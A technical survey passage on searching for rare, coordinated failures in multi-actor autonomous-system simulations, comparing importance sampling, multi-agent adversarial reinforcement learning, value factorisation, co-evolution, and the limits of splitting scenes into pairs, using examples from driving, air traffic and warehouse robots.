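Their proposed method builds one component around each failure that adaptive stress testing finds, but their experiment tested a related method in which a learned policy chooses the disturbance from the current state. In the experiment, a small aircraft lands in gusty wind and fails if it drifts too far to the left or right. The gusts have to keep pushing the same way to cause a failure, so the disturbances depend on each other over time, but there is no second actor. The true failure probability is 4.023 × 10⁻¹³. With 25,000 training runs and 10 million sampling runs, the estimate was 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, or 19% too low, with a standard deviation of 1.378 × 10⁻¹³. The gap is well within one standard deviation, and plain sampling could not practically estimate a probability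 this small. They warn that incomplete training consistently produces underestimates, and they suggest also running plain Monte Carlo to get an independent upper bound.

A mixture needs a component for each pattern, and the number of patterns grows quickly. Ten cars form 45 pairs, so with six possible disturbances per car, two cars can misbehave together in 1,620 ways in a single step. A long run has too many patterns to list, so the method has to find the ones that matter.

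Fitting the components is also difficult. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) compares two kinds of mixture, each with eight bell-shaped components. In the first, a component can represent any correlation between the random inputs. With 200 inputs, that takes 20,100 numbers per component, which the method must fit from about 2,000 selected runs per round. The second allows correlations along only eight directions, which takes about 1,600 numbers per component. The table shows each kind's average error in the failure probability after tuning with the cross-entropy method.

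| Problem | Random inputs | Any correlation | Eight directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test function with four failure regions | 60 | −99.9% | +0.1% |
| Vibrating system with two failure regions | 200 | −99.9% | +0.4% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 202 | −99.9% | −49% |

The more flexible mixture missed almost all of the failure probability. On the F-16 problem it produced only stalls, while the restricted mixture also produced ground collisions. Yet the flexible mixture scored higher there on a standard measure of how well samples cover the known failures, so a good score on that measure doesn't guarantee that a search has found every kind of failure. None of the three problems involves other actors, but limited data is also a problem when testing with several cars, because a tester who wants a proposal to represent dependence between them has to estimate it from a limited number of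 failing runs.

Other recent methods try to keep the components from missing a failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) adjusts the number of components during the search and uses a distribution with heavier tails. In a test with three failure regions, the third is easy to miss, and missing it biases the estimate. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes components apart so they don't all converge on the same failure.

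### Letting the proposal depend on the state

Another fix is to let each step's probabilities depend on what has already happened. If car 1 brakes at one step, the state records it, and the proposal can stop car 2 from braking at the next. This can coordinate disturbances across the run even when the draws within each step are independent.

Delecki and colleagues' 2024 method works this way. They compared it with their version of the cross-entropy method, which used the same distribution in every state. The table shows average errors over ten trials, with a minus sign where the estimates were too low.

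| Problem | Same distribution in every state | Distribution depends on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −54% | −4% |
| Car and pedestrian at a crosswalk | −22% | −2% |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | −18% | −5% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | +63% | +6% |

On the aircraft problem, the fixed distribution mostly sent the intruder below the other aircraft, while the state-dependent one sent it above and below about equally. The +63% for the F-16 is too noisy to interpret because its standard deviation across trials was 175%. The two methods are also trained differently, so state dependence may not account for the whole improvement.

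State dependence can't coordinate two cars within the same step, because the state doesn't yet show what either will do. To coordinate them, the search can draw the cars in order and let each car's probabilities depend on the previous car's disturbance. Doerr and Krejca tested a model of this kind on their matching-pairs problem. For most string lengths, it found between 10,000 and 45,000 different solutions in a run, and for strings of 70 bits or more it never repeated one.

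For the four cars in the left-turn scene, independent proposals need 24 free probabilities in each state, a chain needs 132, and a full joint distribution needs 2,400. A chain can represent "exactly one of these two cars brakes" if the two cars are neighbours in the order. Doerr and Krejca's algorithm derives the order from the best samples, so it too can represent a dependence only after sampling examples of it.

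## Giving each actor its own adversary

Reinforcement learning can also split the adversary by training one policy per actor. Each policy chooses its actor's disturbances based on what that actor observes. Every actor stays in the simulation during training, so each policy learns how the ego vehicle reacts to the whole scene, which the pair tables can't capture. In the left-turn scene, four policies would each choose among seven disturbances, instead of one policy choosing among 2,401 combinations.

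A tester can also reuse such policies. Aréchiga and Deshmukh (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, trained adversaries to test a self-driving car, constraining them to behave reasonably. The adversaries still worked when the car or its surroundings changed.

Because several adversaries learn at the same time, it is hard to decide which ones to reward when the ego vehicle crashes.

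### Rewarding the cars that caused the failure

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate policy for each car around an ego vehicle with a rule-based driver. Adversaries rewarded only for causing a crash ram the ego vehicle. With two adversaries trained this way, the ego vehicle failed in all 1,000 test runs, but each adversary also failed in 98% of them.

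Wachi gave each adversary a personal reward for keeping to its lane and arriving quickly. This reward serves roughly the same purpose as the likelihood term in adaptive stress testing, but it doesn't assign a probability to the behaviour, so the results can't show how likely a failure is.

After each failure, the method looks for the adversaries responsible by running the simulation again with some of them removed.

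1. Run the ego vehicle with each adversary alone. Any adversary that still causes a failure is a class 1 contributor.
2. Run it with each pair of the remaining adversaries. Those that cause a failure together are class 2 contributors.
3. Continue with larger groups up to a chosen size K.

Only contributors receive the failure reward, and they receive more of it for the time steps they spent close to the ego vehicle. With ten adversaries, there are 10 runs for single cars, 45 for pairs and 120 for triples. Wachi argues that a small K is enough because few cars interact in a typical accident. A car can still be misclassified, because removing it also removes the effect of its normal driving.

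The table shows how often the ego vehicle failed in a 3D driving simulator as Wachi added parts of the method. Failures include arriving very late.

| Training | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Plus a reward for failures | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Plus spreading that reward over time steps by closeness | 42.3% | 56.7% |
| Plus identifying contributors | 65.6% | 69.2% |
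| Plus sampling failed and successful runs separately | 78.1% | 84.5% |

Spreading the reward over time steps produced the largest gain. The gain was nearly as large with one adversary, when there was no other adversary to share credit with, so most of it has little to do with splitting by actor. Identifying contributors also raised the failure rate with one adversary, from 42.3% to 65.6%, even though there was only one car to identify. The smaller rise with two adversaries is therefore weak evidence that finding the responsible car helps.

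Wachi doesn't report how many failures were coordinated, though the classes could have shown this. In the failure the paper illustrates, a single adversary causes the ego vehicle to hit a rock.

### Thirty aircraft and one shared network

Guo and colleagues also rewarded each adversary separately, but trained a single network for all of them. In their simulated airspace, 30 aircraft per episode fly along two routes that cross once. The system under test controls most of the aircraft by issuing speed advisories, and adversaries control one, two or five. Every 12 seconds, each adversary slows down, holds its speed or speeds up, based on its own state and the five closest aircraft.

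Its reward depends on d, the distance to the nearest aircraft in nautical miles:

- 1 if d is below 3, which counts as a conflict;
- α + δd, which lies between 0 and 1, if d is at least 3 but below 10;
- 0 otherwise.

An adversary's run ends at its first conflict. The reward has no likelihood term, so the search doesn't favour plausible conflicts over implausible ones.

The network learns from the pooled experience of all the adversaries during training. Each adversary then runs its own copy, so a tester can add more adversaries without retraining. Guo and colleagues also reassigned the roles at random in each training episode so that the policy couldn't rely on, for example, always flying behind its target.

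They compared the learned policy with one that picks one of the three actions at random, over 200 episodes each. The table gives the average number of aircraft in conflict per episode. "Ordinary" aircraft are those flown by the system under test.

| Adversaries | Policy | Between adversaries | Adversary and ordinary aircraft | Between ordinary aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 0.00 | 1.84 | 0.18 | 2.02 |
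| 1 | Random | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Learned | 0.03 | 3.52 | 0.34 | 3.89 |
| 2 | Random | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.21 | 2.12 |
| 5 | Learned | 0.16 | 4.97 | 0.17 | 5.30 |
| 5 | Random | 0.40 | 4.53 | 0.27 | 5.20 |

The learned policy's lead over the random policy was 68% with one adversary, 83% with two and only 2% with five. Under the random policy, the total stayed just over one aircraft per adversary. Under the learned policy, it was about two per adversary with one or two adversaries and fell to 1.06 with five.

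A ceiling on the number of conflicts is a possible explanation, but five adversaries stayed well below it. If a conflict counts both aircraft, and an adversary's run ends at its first conflict, each adversary can add only about two to the total. A single adversary came close to that limit. Five could have added about ten, but conflicts involving them came to only 5.13.

A further experiment by Guo and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that five adversaries are too many to train together because each one's surroundings keep changing as the others learn. They added aircraft that had lost communication and held a constant speed. With five adversaries and one such aircraft, the learned policy scored 9.11 and the random policy 5.56, a lead of 64%. With two adversaries and one such aircraft, the random policy was slightly ahead, at 3.26 to 3.14.

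The lead therefore doesn't shrink steadily as adversaries are added. Uneven training would produce a pattern like this, but the study reports one result per setting and no repeated training runs, so the cause is unknown.

Conflicts between two ordinary aircraft are especially interesting because the system under test was flying both. With two adversaries, the learned policy led to more aircraft in such conflicts than the random policy did (0.34 per episode against 0.21), but with five it led to fewer (0.17 against 0.27). Over 200 episodes, the last two rates amount to 34 and 54 aircraft, so chance could explain much of the difference. In the tests with lost communication, the learned policy produced more of these conflicts in nine of twelve settings.

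Guo and colleagues suggest that shared training taught the adversaries to cooperate in pushing other aircraft together. The reward doesn't directly encourage this, because it depends only on each adversary's distance to its nearest neighbour. The study doesn't report how many conflicts occur under the usual speed limits with no adversary present, so some of the observed conflicts may have nothing to do with the adversaries.

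### What a shared network can't tell apart

A shared network gives the same action probabilities to any two actors with the same observations. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this property agent invariance, which means that swapping two agents' observations swaps their actions and changes nothing else.

A shared policy wastes half its attempts, as independent proposals do, if a failure needs exactly one of two cars to brake and both cars observe the same thing. Sunehag and colleagues solve this by adding an identifier to each agent's observations, so that a single network can learn different roles. In the airspace study, the adversaries usually differ in position and speed, so the network can already distinguish them.

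### One reward for the whole team

The search can give all the adversaries the same reward instead of separate ones. They then form a team against the ego vehicle, so the tester can use methods from research on cooperating agents. The search can also reward the team for failures that no single adversary is close to, such as a conflict between two ordinary aircraft.

Sunehag and colleagues describe two ways learning from a team reward goes wrong. If each agent learns independently, it may receive a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight. If one central learner controls everyone, it may leave some agents idle. Their example is a football team whose weaker player stops shooting because its shots lower the team's average result. In a failure search, a car that can cause a crash alone could make every other car idle in the same way.

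Their remedy, value decomposition networks (VDN), represents the team's value as a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₘ(hₘ, aₘ),

where hᵢ is what actor i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. Training compares the sum with the team's reward and adjusts all the terms together. This is the main difference from a fixed sum of pair values, where the solver computes each term in a separate simulation. Once training is complete, each actor picks the action with its own highest value, and together these choices maximise the sum.

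In adaptive stress testing, the likelihood term splits exactly into a sum over actors when their disturbances are independent, because their log probabilities add. The reward for causing a failure may not split this way.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replace the sum with a more flexible function that can only rise or stay level when one actor's value rises:

∂Q_total / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every actor i.

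A small mixing network with non-negative weights computes the total from the actors' individual values, and other networks set those weights from the full state. Each actor can still choose separately, because raising its own value never lowers the total.

Rashid and colleagues show the difference with a two-step game. In the first step, one agent chooses between two games. In game A, the team gets 7 whatever the agents do. In game B, it gets 0 if both pick the first action, 1 if they pick different actions and 8 if both pick the second. The best choice is game B, where the team can get 8. If game B's four payoffs are weighted equally, the closest fit using a sum of per-agent values is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. VDN learned nearly these values. It chose game A because its value for the best outcome in game B was 6.51, which is less than 7. QMIX learned 0, 1, 1 and 8 and chose game B.

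QMIX succeeds in game B because the second action is better for each agent whatever the other does. Rashid and colleagues point out that QMIX can't exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same time step. Many coordinated failures involve this kind of dependence.

### A game in which both actors learn to wait

Suppose two actors can each wait or cause a disturbance. The team loses 6 points for each disturbance, because disturbances are unlikely, and earns 20 points for a failure, which requires a disturbance from both actors.

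| | Actor 2 waits | Actor 2 acts |
|---|---|---|
| Actor 1 waits | 0 | −6 |
| Actor 1 acts | −6 | 8 |

The best choice is for both to act. But suppose each actor initially acts with probability 0.024, the chance that a given car in the left-turn scene is disturbed at a given step. From actor 1's point of view, the average results are:

- acting: 0.024 × 8 + 0.976 × (−6) = −5.66;
- waiting: 0.024 × (−6) + 0.976 × 0 = −0.14.

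Both actors therefore learn to wait. This makes acting look even worse, since each partner now acts less often.

Researchers call this trap relative overgeneralisation. *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the idea to a 2006 study of coordination games. *CURO* (2022) reports that VDN and QMIX are prone to it, and that it also occurs in policy-gradient methods, which Wachi used, as did Guo and colleagues.

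In training, VDN and QMIX weight each joint action by how often the search tries it. In this game, both actors act in only about one in 1,700 tries, but exactly one acts in nearly 5% of tries. The closest sum under these weights is as follows.

| Joint action | True value | Best sum | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| One acts | −6 | −5.53 | −5.83 |
| Both act | 8 | −11.05 | −5.83 |

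The sum penalizes two disturbances twice as much as one, so it gives the best joint action the lowest value. The monotonic fit, the best that QMIX could do, avoids the extra penalty but still ranks waiting first. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar result for its Climb Game, in which agents earn a high reward only if they all choose one particular action. Only one of the factored value functions ranked that joint action correctly, and another gave it a large negative value.

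The result depends on how the actors explore. If the partner acts with probability p, acting scores 20p − 6 points more than waiting, so acting is better when p exceeds 0.3. Actors that begin by choosing at random between the two options would each act half the time and learn to cause the failure. With seven options per car, random choice produces any particular disturbance only 14% of the time, so if the failure requires one particular disturbance from each car, both cars learn to wait.

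*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses such traps as stable points, which are joint actions that training keeps returning to. Our game has two stable points for VDN, because training reinforces whichever preference both actors start with. Suppose each actor takes its preferred action but chooses at random 10% of the time. If both prefer to wait, each acts 5% of the time, and acting is on average 5 points worse than waiting. If both prefer to act, each acts 95% of the time, and acting is on average 13 points better.

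Tao and colleagues also found weaknesses in several later methods meant to overcome the limits of QMIX. With weighted QMIX, the best joint action is sometimes not a stable point. QPLEX can have several inferior stable points. With ResQ, the best joint action is the only stable point, but training can lose it after finding it.

Their own method trains in rounds. Each round counts only improvements on the joint action found in the previous round and sets all other payoffs to zero. If our actors settle on waiting in the first round, the payoffs in the next round are 0 for waiting together or acting alone and 8 for acting together. Acting is then worth 0.024 × 8 = 0.19 on average and waiting is worth nothing, so both actors learn to act. The search still has to try the rare combination often enough to learn from it.

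Another option is to give up the split for actors that need to coordinate. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) learns a separate payoff function for each connected pair of agents. With two actors, one function can hold all four values in our table.

The experiments behind these methods used matrix games, mazes, predator-prey tasks and the video game StarCraft II, where teams try to win rather than make another system fail. Agents in those settings often have to choose separately because they can't see everything their teammates see. A tester controls every actor in the simulation, and could let them share information and choose disturbances jointly wherever the number of combinations is manageable.

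### Evolving a population for each actor

Cooperative co-evolution splits a search without training policies. Potter and De Jong proposed it in 1994, as Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*. It could be applied to a traffic scene by splitting the search by actor.

1. Create a population for each car, in which every member is a full sequence of disturbances for that car.
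2. Combine each member with partners from the other populations to make complete scenes.
3. Simulate each scene and score how close it comes to a failure.
4. Give each member a score based on the scenes it took part in.
5. Keep the best members, recombine and mutate them, and return to step 2.

A member's score depends on its partners, and some scoring rules can lead to the same trap as before. If a member is scored on its average result and 2.4% of the partners act, acting scores −5.66, as before, and dies out. If it is scored on its best result with any partner, one suitable partner is enough to give acting a score of 8, while waiting never scores above 0. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses the best result and cites earlier studies in which it worked better than the average or the worst. A similar remedy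 in reinforcement learning is lenient learning, in which agents are forgiving about past experiences. *Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) lists it as one of two main ways to reduce relative overgeneralisation.

Taking the best result helps only if a member meets a suitable partner. The chance of meeting one that acts is 22% with 10 random partners and 52% with 30. Simulations in the study by Sharifi and colleagues took about five minutes each, so pairing 50 members with 30 partners each would take about 125 hours per generation. To save time, both studies keep a small archive of partners that includes the best member and some others chosen for variety. A member's best result can also come from luck. Sharifi and colleagues note that pedestrians in their simulator, CARLA, move at random, so a good score may reflect what a pedestrian happened to do.

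Both studies found more failures or near-failures than simpler searches did, but neither split the search by actor. Sharifi and colleagues evolved one population of driving conditions, such as the road, the weather and the number of pedestrians, and another of outputs from the car's object detector. Yousefizadeh and colleagues evolved complete driving scenes in one population and changes to those scenes, such as adding a pedestrian, in the other. They looked for changes that the self-driving system responded to wrongly, for example by failing to slow down when visibility fell.

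In the second study, each member of the scene population contains all the other vehicles and pedestrians, so the search never has to match one car's behaviour with another's. These results support co-evolution between different kinds of input, but they don't show that it can find coordinated failures with one population per car. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) works with individual vehicles, but it selects the most influential ones and optimises their paths for their combined threat.

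## What the splits assume, and the coordinated failures they hide

Whether a split search can find a failure depends partly on how many actors have to behave abnormally for it to happen. This number is the failure's interaction order. To define it exactly, let F be a set of failing runs that the tester counts as one kind of failure, such as "the ego vehicle stops halfway across and car 2 hits it". For each run τ in F, let A(τ) be the set of actors with at least one disturbance during the run. The interaction order is the size of the smallest such set:

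order(F) = min |A(τ)| over all runs τ in F.

A crash that can happen while every actor behaves normally has order zero. The five-car collision with the misleading turn signal has order one, because it needs only one car to do something unusual.

Software testers use a similar measure, the t-way interaction, which is a combination of particular values for t inputs. According to *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023), studies of real systems found that tests covering every two-way combination detect about half of software faults, and tests covering every six-way combination detect over 99%. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites over 90% for two- to four-way combinations and warns that a fault may need more inputs than the tests combine. These figures don't apply directly to actors, because a single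 car contributes many inputs, such as when it brakes, how hard, and whether it signals. If all the inputs in a six-way fault belong to one car, the fault has an interaction order of one.

### What a limit on disturbed actors rules out

A search that disturbs at most k actors per run cannot find a failure whose order is greater than k, even with a larger budget or a better learning algorithm. If it did, the run τ it found would belong to F, and A(τ) would contain at most k actors. But the order is the smallest size of A(τ) over all runs τ in F, so the order would be at most k, which is a contradiction.

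In the left-turn scene, about 53% of natural 19-step runs contain disturbances to at most one car, and about 85% to at most two. A search with k = 1 therefore excludes nearly half of natural runs, and a search with k = 2 excludes about 15%.

The proof applies only if the limit covers the whole run. A search that disturbs one car per time step can still disturb all four over a run, so it misses fewer failures. The proof also requires the other actors to behave normally, with no random disturbances. In the highway tests by Feng and colleagues, the search changed the probabilities of one vehicle's actions and left the other vehicles to their natural random behaviour, so failures of any order could still occur by chance.

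A pair subproblem excludes more than a full-scene search with k = 1 because it removes the other actors as well as their disturbances, so it can miss failures of order one. For example, the driving policy that brakes halfway across when car 1 speeds up stops in the path of car 2. Both pair values are zero, but the crash has order one because only car 1 behaves unusually. A search that kept both cars in the simulation and disturbed only car 1 could find it.

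### When one cause disturbs several actors

The probability models behind these searches multiply the actors' separate probabilities, which is correct only if their disturbances are independent. Real drivers often behave oddly for a shared reason, such as ice, low sun or a siren. Cars can also run the same software, and a single update can change two million vehicles overnight, as Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) note in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*.

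Suppose each of two cars brakes hard with probability 0.001 at a given step. If they brake independently, both do so with probability 0.001², or 10⁻⁶. Now suppose that a tenth of each car's hard braking has a shared cause that makes both cars brake. The shared cause then has probability 0.0001, and each car brakes for reasons of its own with probability 0.0009:

P(both brake) ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

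This is about a hundred times the figure for independent braking. Each car still brakes with probability 0.001, so a tester who collects data on one car at a time will not notice the error. If the shared cause affects four cars, the probability that all four brake rises from 10⁻¹² to about 10⁻⁴, a factor of 100 million.

If a crash needs both cars to brake, the estimated failure probability will be about a hundred times too low. A search for the most likely failure will also rank the crash too low, because it gives the two hard brakings a penalty of 13.8. The correct penalty is 9.2, the same as for two medium slowdowns.

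A joint search that uses the same probabilities has the same error, but splitting makes the error easier to overlook because no pair subproblem contains two cars that could brake together.

The product rule for combining values assumes independence, but the sum is an upper bound even without it, as long as the values come from the full scene. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses this bound to check teams of agents that have learned to communicate while moving around a grid.

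The bound becomes loose as teams grow. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and at a collision probability of 0.03% per pair the sum is 1.35%, which exceeds the paper's safety threshold of 1%. Errors also add up across pairs. Seven agents form 21 pairs, and an error of up to 0.08 percentage points in each could change the total by up to 1.68 points, which is more than the threshold. The paper nevertheless concludes that the total would still be well below 1%.

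A tester can fix the probability model by treating the shared cause as a separate disturbance. For example, "ice at the junction" would have probability 0.0001 and make both cars brake. The remaining disturbances are then independent, and a crash that used to need two disturbances now needs one. If the search has already produced runs in which both cars brake, the tester can keep them and recompute their weights with the corrected probabilities.

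### When a deleted actor matters

Solving the scene in pairs assumes that the deleted actors don't affect whether the ego vehicle hits the remaining one. This is false if a deleted actor blocks the escape route. Suppose a car cuts in sharply and the ego vehicle can avoid it only by moving into the next lane, where a truck is driving normally. In the full scene, the ego vehicle hits the car or the truck. Without the truck, it can change lanes safely, and without the car, nothing makes it change lanes, so both subproblems can have a value of zero.

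Deleting an actor can also hide a collision that the actor causes indirectly. If a car brakes suddenly, the driver behind may swerve around it into the ego vehicle. The subproblem that keeps only the swerving car has no braking car to cause the swerve. Adding "swerves" to the list of disturbances would let the search produce the collision but would give it the wrong probability, since drivers swerve much more often when the car ahead brakes hard than on an empty road.

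One actor can also hide another from view. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* includes a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. A subproblem with only the pedestrian would give the ego vehicle a clear view and more time to stop. The researchers recreated a scene of this kind on a closed road, and a test vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 trials. They report no trials without the obstruction, so we don't know how many of the 11 failures it caused.

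The same study tested LMDrive, a driving system built on a large vision-language model. Its average driving score was 87.7 with no other actors, 83.7 with one adversary, and 80.4 with the adversary and background vehicles, some of which followed paths chosen to make the scene more dangerous. The last drop fits the idea that background vehicles matter, but at 3.3 points it is smaller than the reported spreads of 4.7 and 5.5. The comparison also both adds background vehicles and disturbs some of them, so it can't separate the effect of their presence from the effect of their unusual behaviour.

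*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assigns these roles explicitly. In each scene, one primary vehicle is supposed to cause the collision. Up to two support vehicles block the ego vehicle's way out, press it from behind or change the timing, but must not hit it. A failure search guided by pair values would tend to neglect such support vehicles, since a vehicle that endangers the ego vehicle only by blocking its way out has a low pair value, however well it blocks.

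The method produced a collision in 92.6% of scenes when the ego vehicle followed its recorded path. This isn't evidence that the support vehicles help, because an ego vehicle that never reacts won't try to escape, which leaves them nothing to block. With three controllers that react, the method caused collisions in 52% to 55% of 500 scenes after up to five retries. Wang and colleagues don't report these tests without the support vehicles, so their contribution remains unmeasured.

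A milder split keeps the other actors in the simulation while the tester examines one pair. The grid study does this because each agent's behaviour depends on all the agents it communicates with. It still warns that its model may under-represent influence that passes from one agent to another through several intermediaries.

### Failures that need a whole group

Collisions are easy to divide by pair, because the ego vehicle has hit another actor exactly when it has hit car 1, car 2, or one of the others. The combining rules all rely on this property, which other failures don't have.

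The number of actors that must be present for a failure can be much larger than the number that must be disturbed. Suppose four cars reach an unmarked crossroads at the same moment, one from each direction, and each follows the rule of giving way to the car on its right. Each car has another on its right, so nobody moves. If any one car were missing, the driver who would have waited for it could go, and the others could follow. The deadlock therefore needs all four cars, and tests with only two or three would miss it. No driver does anything unusual, so the deadlock's interaction order is zero.

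*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents that act through software. Agents that each behave acceptably can together produce deadlocks, duplicated work or delays, and tests of a single agent generally can't predict these problems. The paper lists competition for shared resources and mistaken assumptions about message order as typical causes. It recommends tests that force agents to interact, including cases in which one agent's well-meant action makes another fail.

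### Three aircraft with the same instruction

Tests of ACAS X prototypes produced a failure of this kind in simulated air traffic. Lee and colleagues placed three aircraft at equal distances around a circle, all heading for its centre, and drew their speeds, altitudes and climb rates at random. Without intervention, their paths would cross after about 40 seconds. All three carried the same prototype and had noise-free sensors. Simulated pilots followed each advisory exactly, after a five-second delay for the first and a three-second delay for later ones.

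The disturbances were the commands pilots gave when they were not following an advisory, drawn from a statistical model of how aircraft fly in US airspace. Adaptive stress testing searched 100 starting arrangements, with 1,000 iterations for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 25. A similar search with two aircraft found one in 18 of 100 encounters. The two rates aren't comparable, because the two-aircraft encounters came from a model of real traffic and that search used 2,000 iterations for each.

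The way the aircraft coordinated caused some of the 25 cases. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and the two exchange messages to settle which will climb and which will descend. With three aircraft, one can receive a climb message from one neighbour and a descend message from the other. Normally it then stays level while the other two fly around it.

In these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. Each got a multi-threat advisory to follow the same climb rate as the others, so they kept closing in without gaining vertical separation. In the example shown, the near-collision happened after 38 seconds. Lee and colleagues say that a number of encounters ended this way but don't give a count. The developers told them that the problem, which they considered very rare, was already known and that the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

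All three aircraft can receive conflicting messages only if the pairwise decisions form a circle, with A passing above B, B above C, and C above A. Three pairs with two possible decisions each give eight combinations, two of which are circles. Each decision is reasonable for its own pair, so a test with two aircraft can't reveal the problem. The near mid-air collision still involves two aircraft, so the failure set divides by pair even though the cause involves all three. The study doesn't report how many pilots had to do something unusual, so the interaction order is unknown.

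Other cases among the 25 had different causes. In one, an aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft below it and a third descending from above, and Lee and colleagues doubted that any good solution existed. They also saw several patterns familiar from two-aircraft encounters, such as sudden aggressive manoeuvres, which the third aircraft usually made worse. A search over pairs of aircraft could have found these patterns but might have misjudged how likely they were.

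### Passing the same test does not make agents compatible

Li, Fiaschi and colleagues at ETH Zurich prove a general result about whether agents that pass separate tests are all safe together. In their setting, a regulator publishes a set of reference agents, and each developer tests its own agent against them without seeing anyone else's.

Agents that are each safe with a reference agent can still be unsafe together. For example, let each agent be a point in the plane, and call a group safe if no two points are more than δ apart. The points that are safe with a single reference point form a disk of radius δ around it. Two points at opposite ends of a diameter are each safe with the reference point, but they are 2δ apart and therefore unsafe together.

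To state the theorem, call a set of agents compatible if every group drawn from it, including groups with several copies of one agent, gives an acceptable outcome. A compatible set is maximal if adding any further agent would make it incompatible. The theorem has two parts:

- The agents that are each compatible with the reference set are exactly the members of all the maximal compatible sets that contain it.
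- These agents are all compatible with one another if and only if there is just one such maximal set.

To prove this, suppose an agent is compatible with the reference set. Together they form a compatible set, which can always be extended to a maximal one. Conversely, any part of a compatible set is compatible, so every member of such a maximal set passes the test. The union of two different maximal sets is larger than either, and a maximal set can't be enlarged and stay compatible, so the union is incompatible.

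Each maximal set corresponds to a convention, such as driving on the left or on the right. An agent can pass the test under either convention if the reference agents don't determine which one applies.

Adding reference agents can make the test strong enough. If a second reference point lies at distance δ from the first, the points that are safe with both form a lens whose tips are about 1.73δ apart, so two points can pass the test and still be unsafe with each other. If a third reference point completes an equilateral triangle with sides of length δ, the safe region shrinks to a rounded triangle in which no two points are more than δ apart, so all points that pass are safe with each other.

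Li, Fiaschi and colleagues also apply the theorem to a line of cars in which the leader makes an emergency stop. For example, the cars might be travelling at 20 m/s with gaps of 20 metres. The reference car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². Cars A and B both react in 0.9 seconds, but A brakes at 6 m/s² and B at 8 m/s².

| Front car | Following car | Space left when both have stopped |
|---|---|---|
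| Reference | A | 2.0 m |
| A | Reference | 10.0 m |
| Reference | B | 10.3 m |
| B | Reference | 1.7 m |
| B | A | −6.3 m (collision) |

Cars A and B are each safe in front of and behind the reference car, but A can't stop in time behind B. The tester can prevent this, still testing each car only against the reference car, by accepting only cars that brake no harder than the reference car and stop within its stopping distance, with an exception for cars that could safely follow even the hardest-braking car possible. To apply this rule, the tester has to record how much space was left, not just whether each car passed.

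In the other case, robots in a simulated warehouse differ only in which nearby cells make them stop when another robot occupies them. Of 256 possible designs, 38 can share the warehouse safely with copies of themselves. But the largest compatible set has only five designs, and most of the 96 maximal compatible sets have two. Designs that yield to the left inevitably collide with designs that yield to the right.

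In the example with points, the danger comes from an untested pair. Testing every pair would be enough in that example, because safety depends only on pairwise distances, but not at the crossroads, where every pair and every group of three passes its test. The theorem covers both cases because it allows the outcome to depend on the whole group.

The left-turn study simulates each car with the ego vehicle but never two other cars without it, so it has the same structure as a test with one reference agent. Leaving out those pairs matters little when only collisions with the ego vehicle count as failures. It matters more in tests like those of Guo and colleagues, where the system under test controls many aircraft and any two can come into conflict.

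### Disturbances that offset each other

Splitting works best when the effects of disturbances add up, so that a disturbance that is dangerous in combination is already somewhat dangerous alone. A search can then build up a coordinated failure one actor at a time. But a disturbance that by itself makes the ego vehicle safer can still cause a crash when combined with another.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving between two cars and has a 0.0005 probability of colliding with each. If the car ahead slows gently, the ego vehicle slows too and leaves a larger gap. If the car behind speeds up, it overtakes and drives off. Suppose also that each disturbance alone reduces the probability of a collision with that car to zero. But if both happen together, the ego vehicle brakes just as the car behind is closing in, and the probability of a collision is 0.4.

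| Disturbance | Sum of pair values | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Car ahead slows | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Car behind speeds up | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Both | 0 | 0.4 |

The sum is correct in the first three cases but completely wrong in the last. A search that used the sum would pick the first disturbance half as often as it occurs naturally and would never add the second. The same problem arises in the game where two actors both learn to wait, because either actor loses by acting alone.

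Some evidence from simulated driving suggests that the effects of disturbing several actors don't simply add up. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, the ego vehicle collided in 80.3% of runs when the method altered the paths of two background vehicles, 82% with four and 78.1% with six. The researchers suspect that six vehicles behaving strangely made the ego vehicle drive more cautiously.

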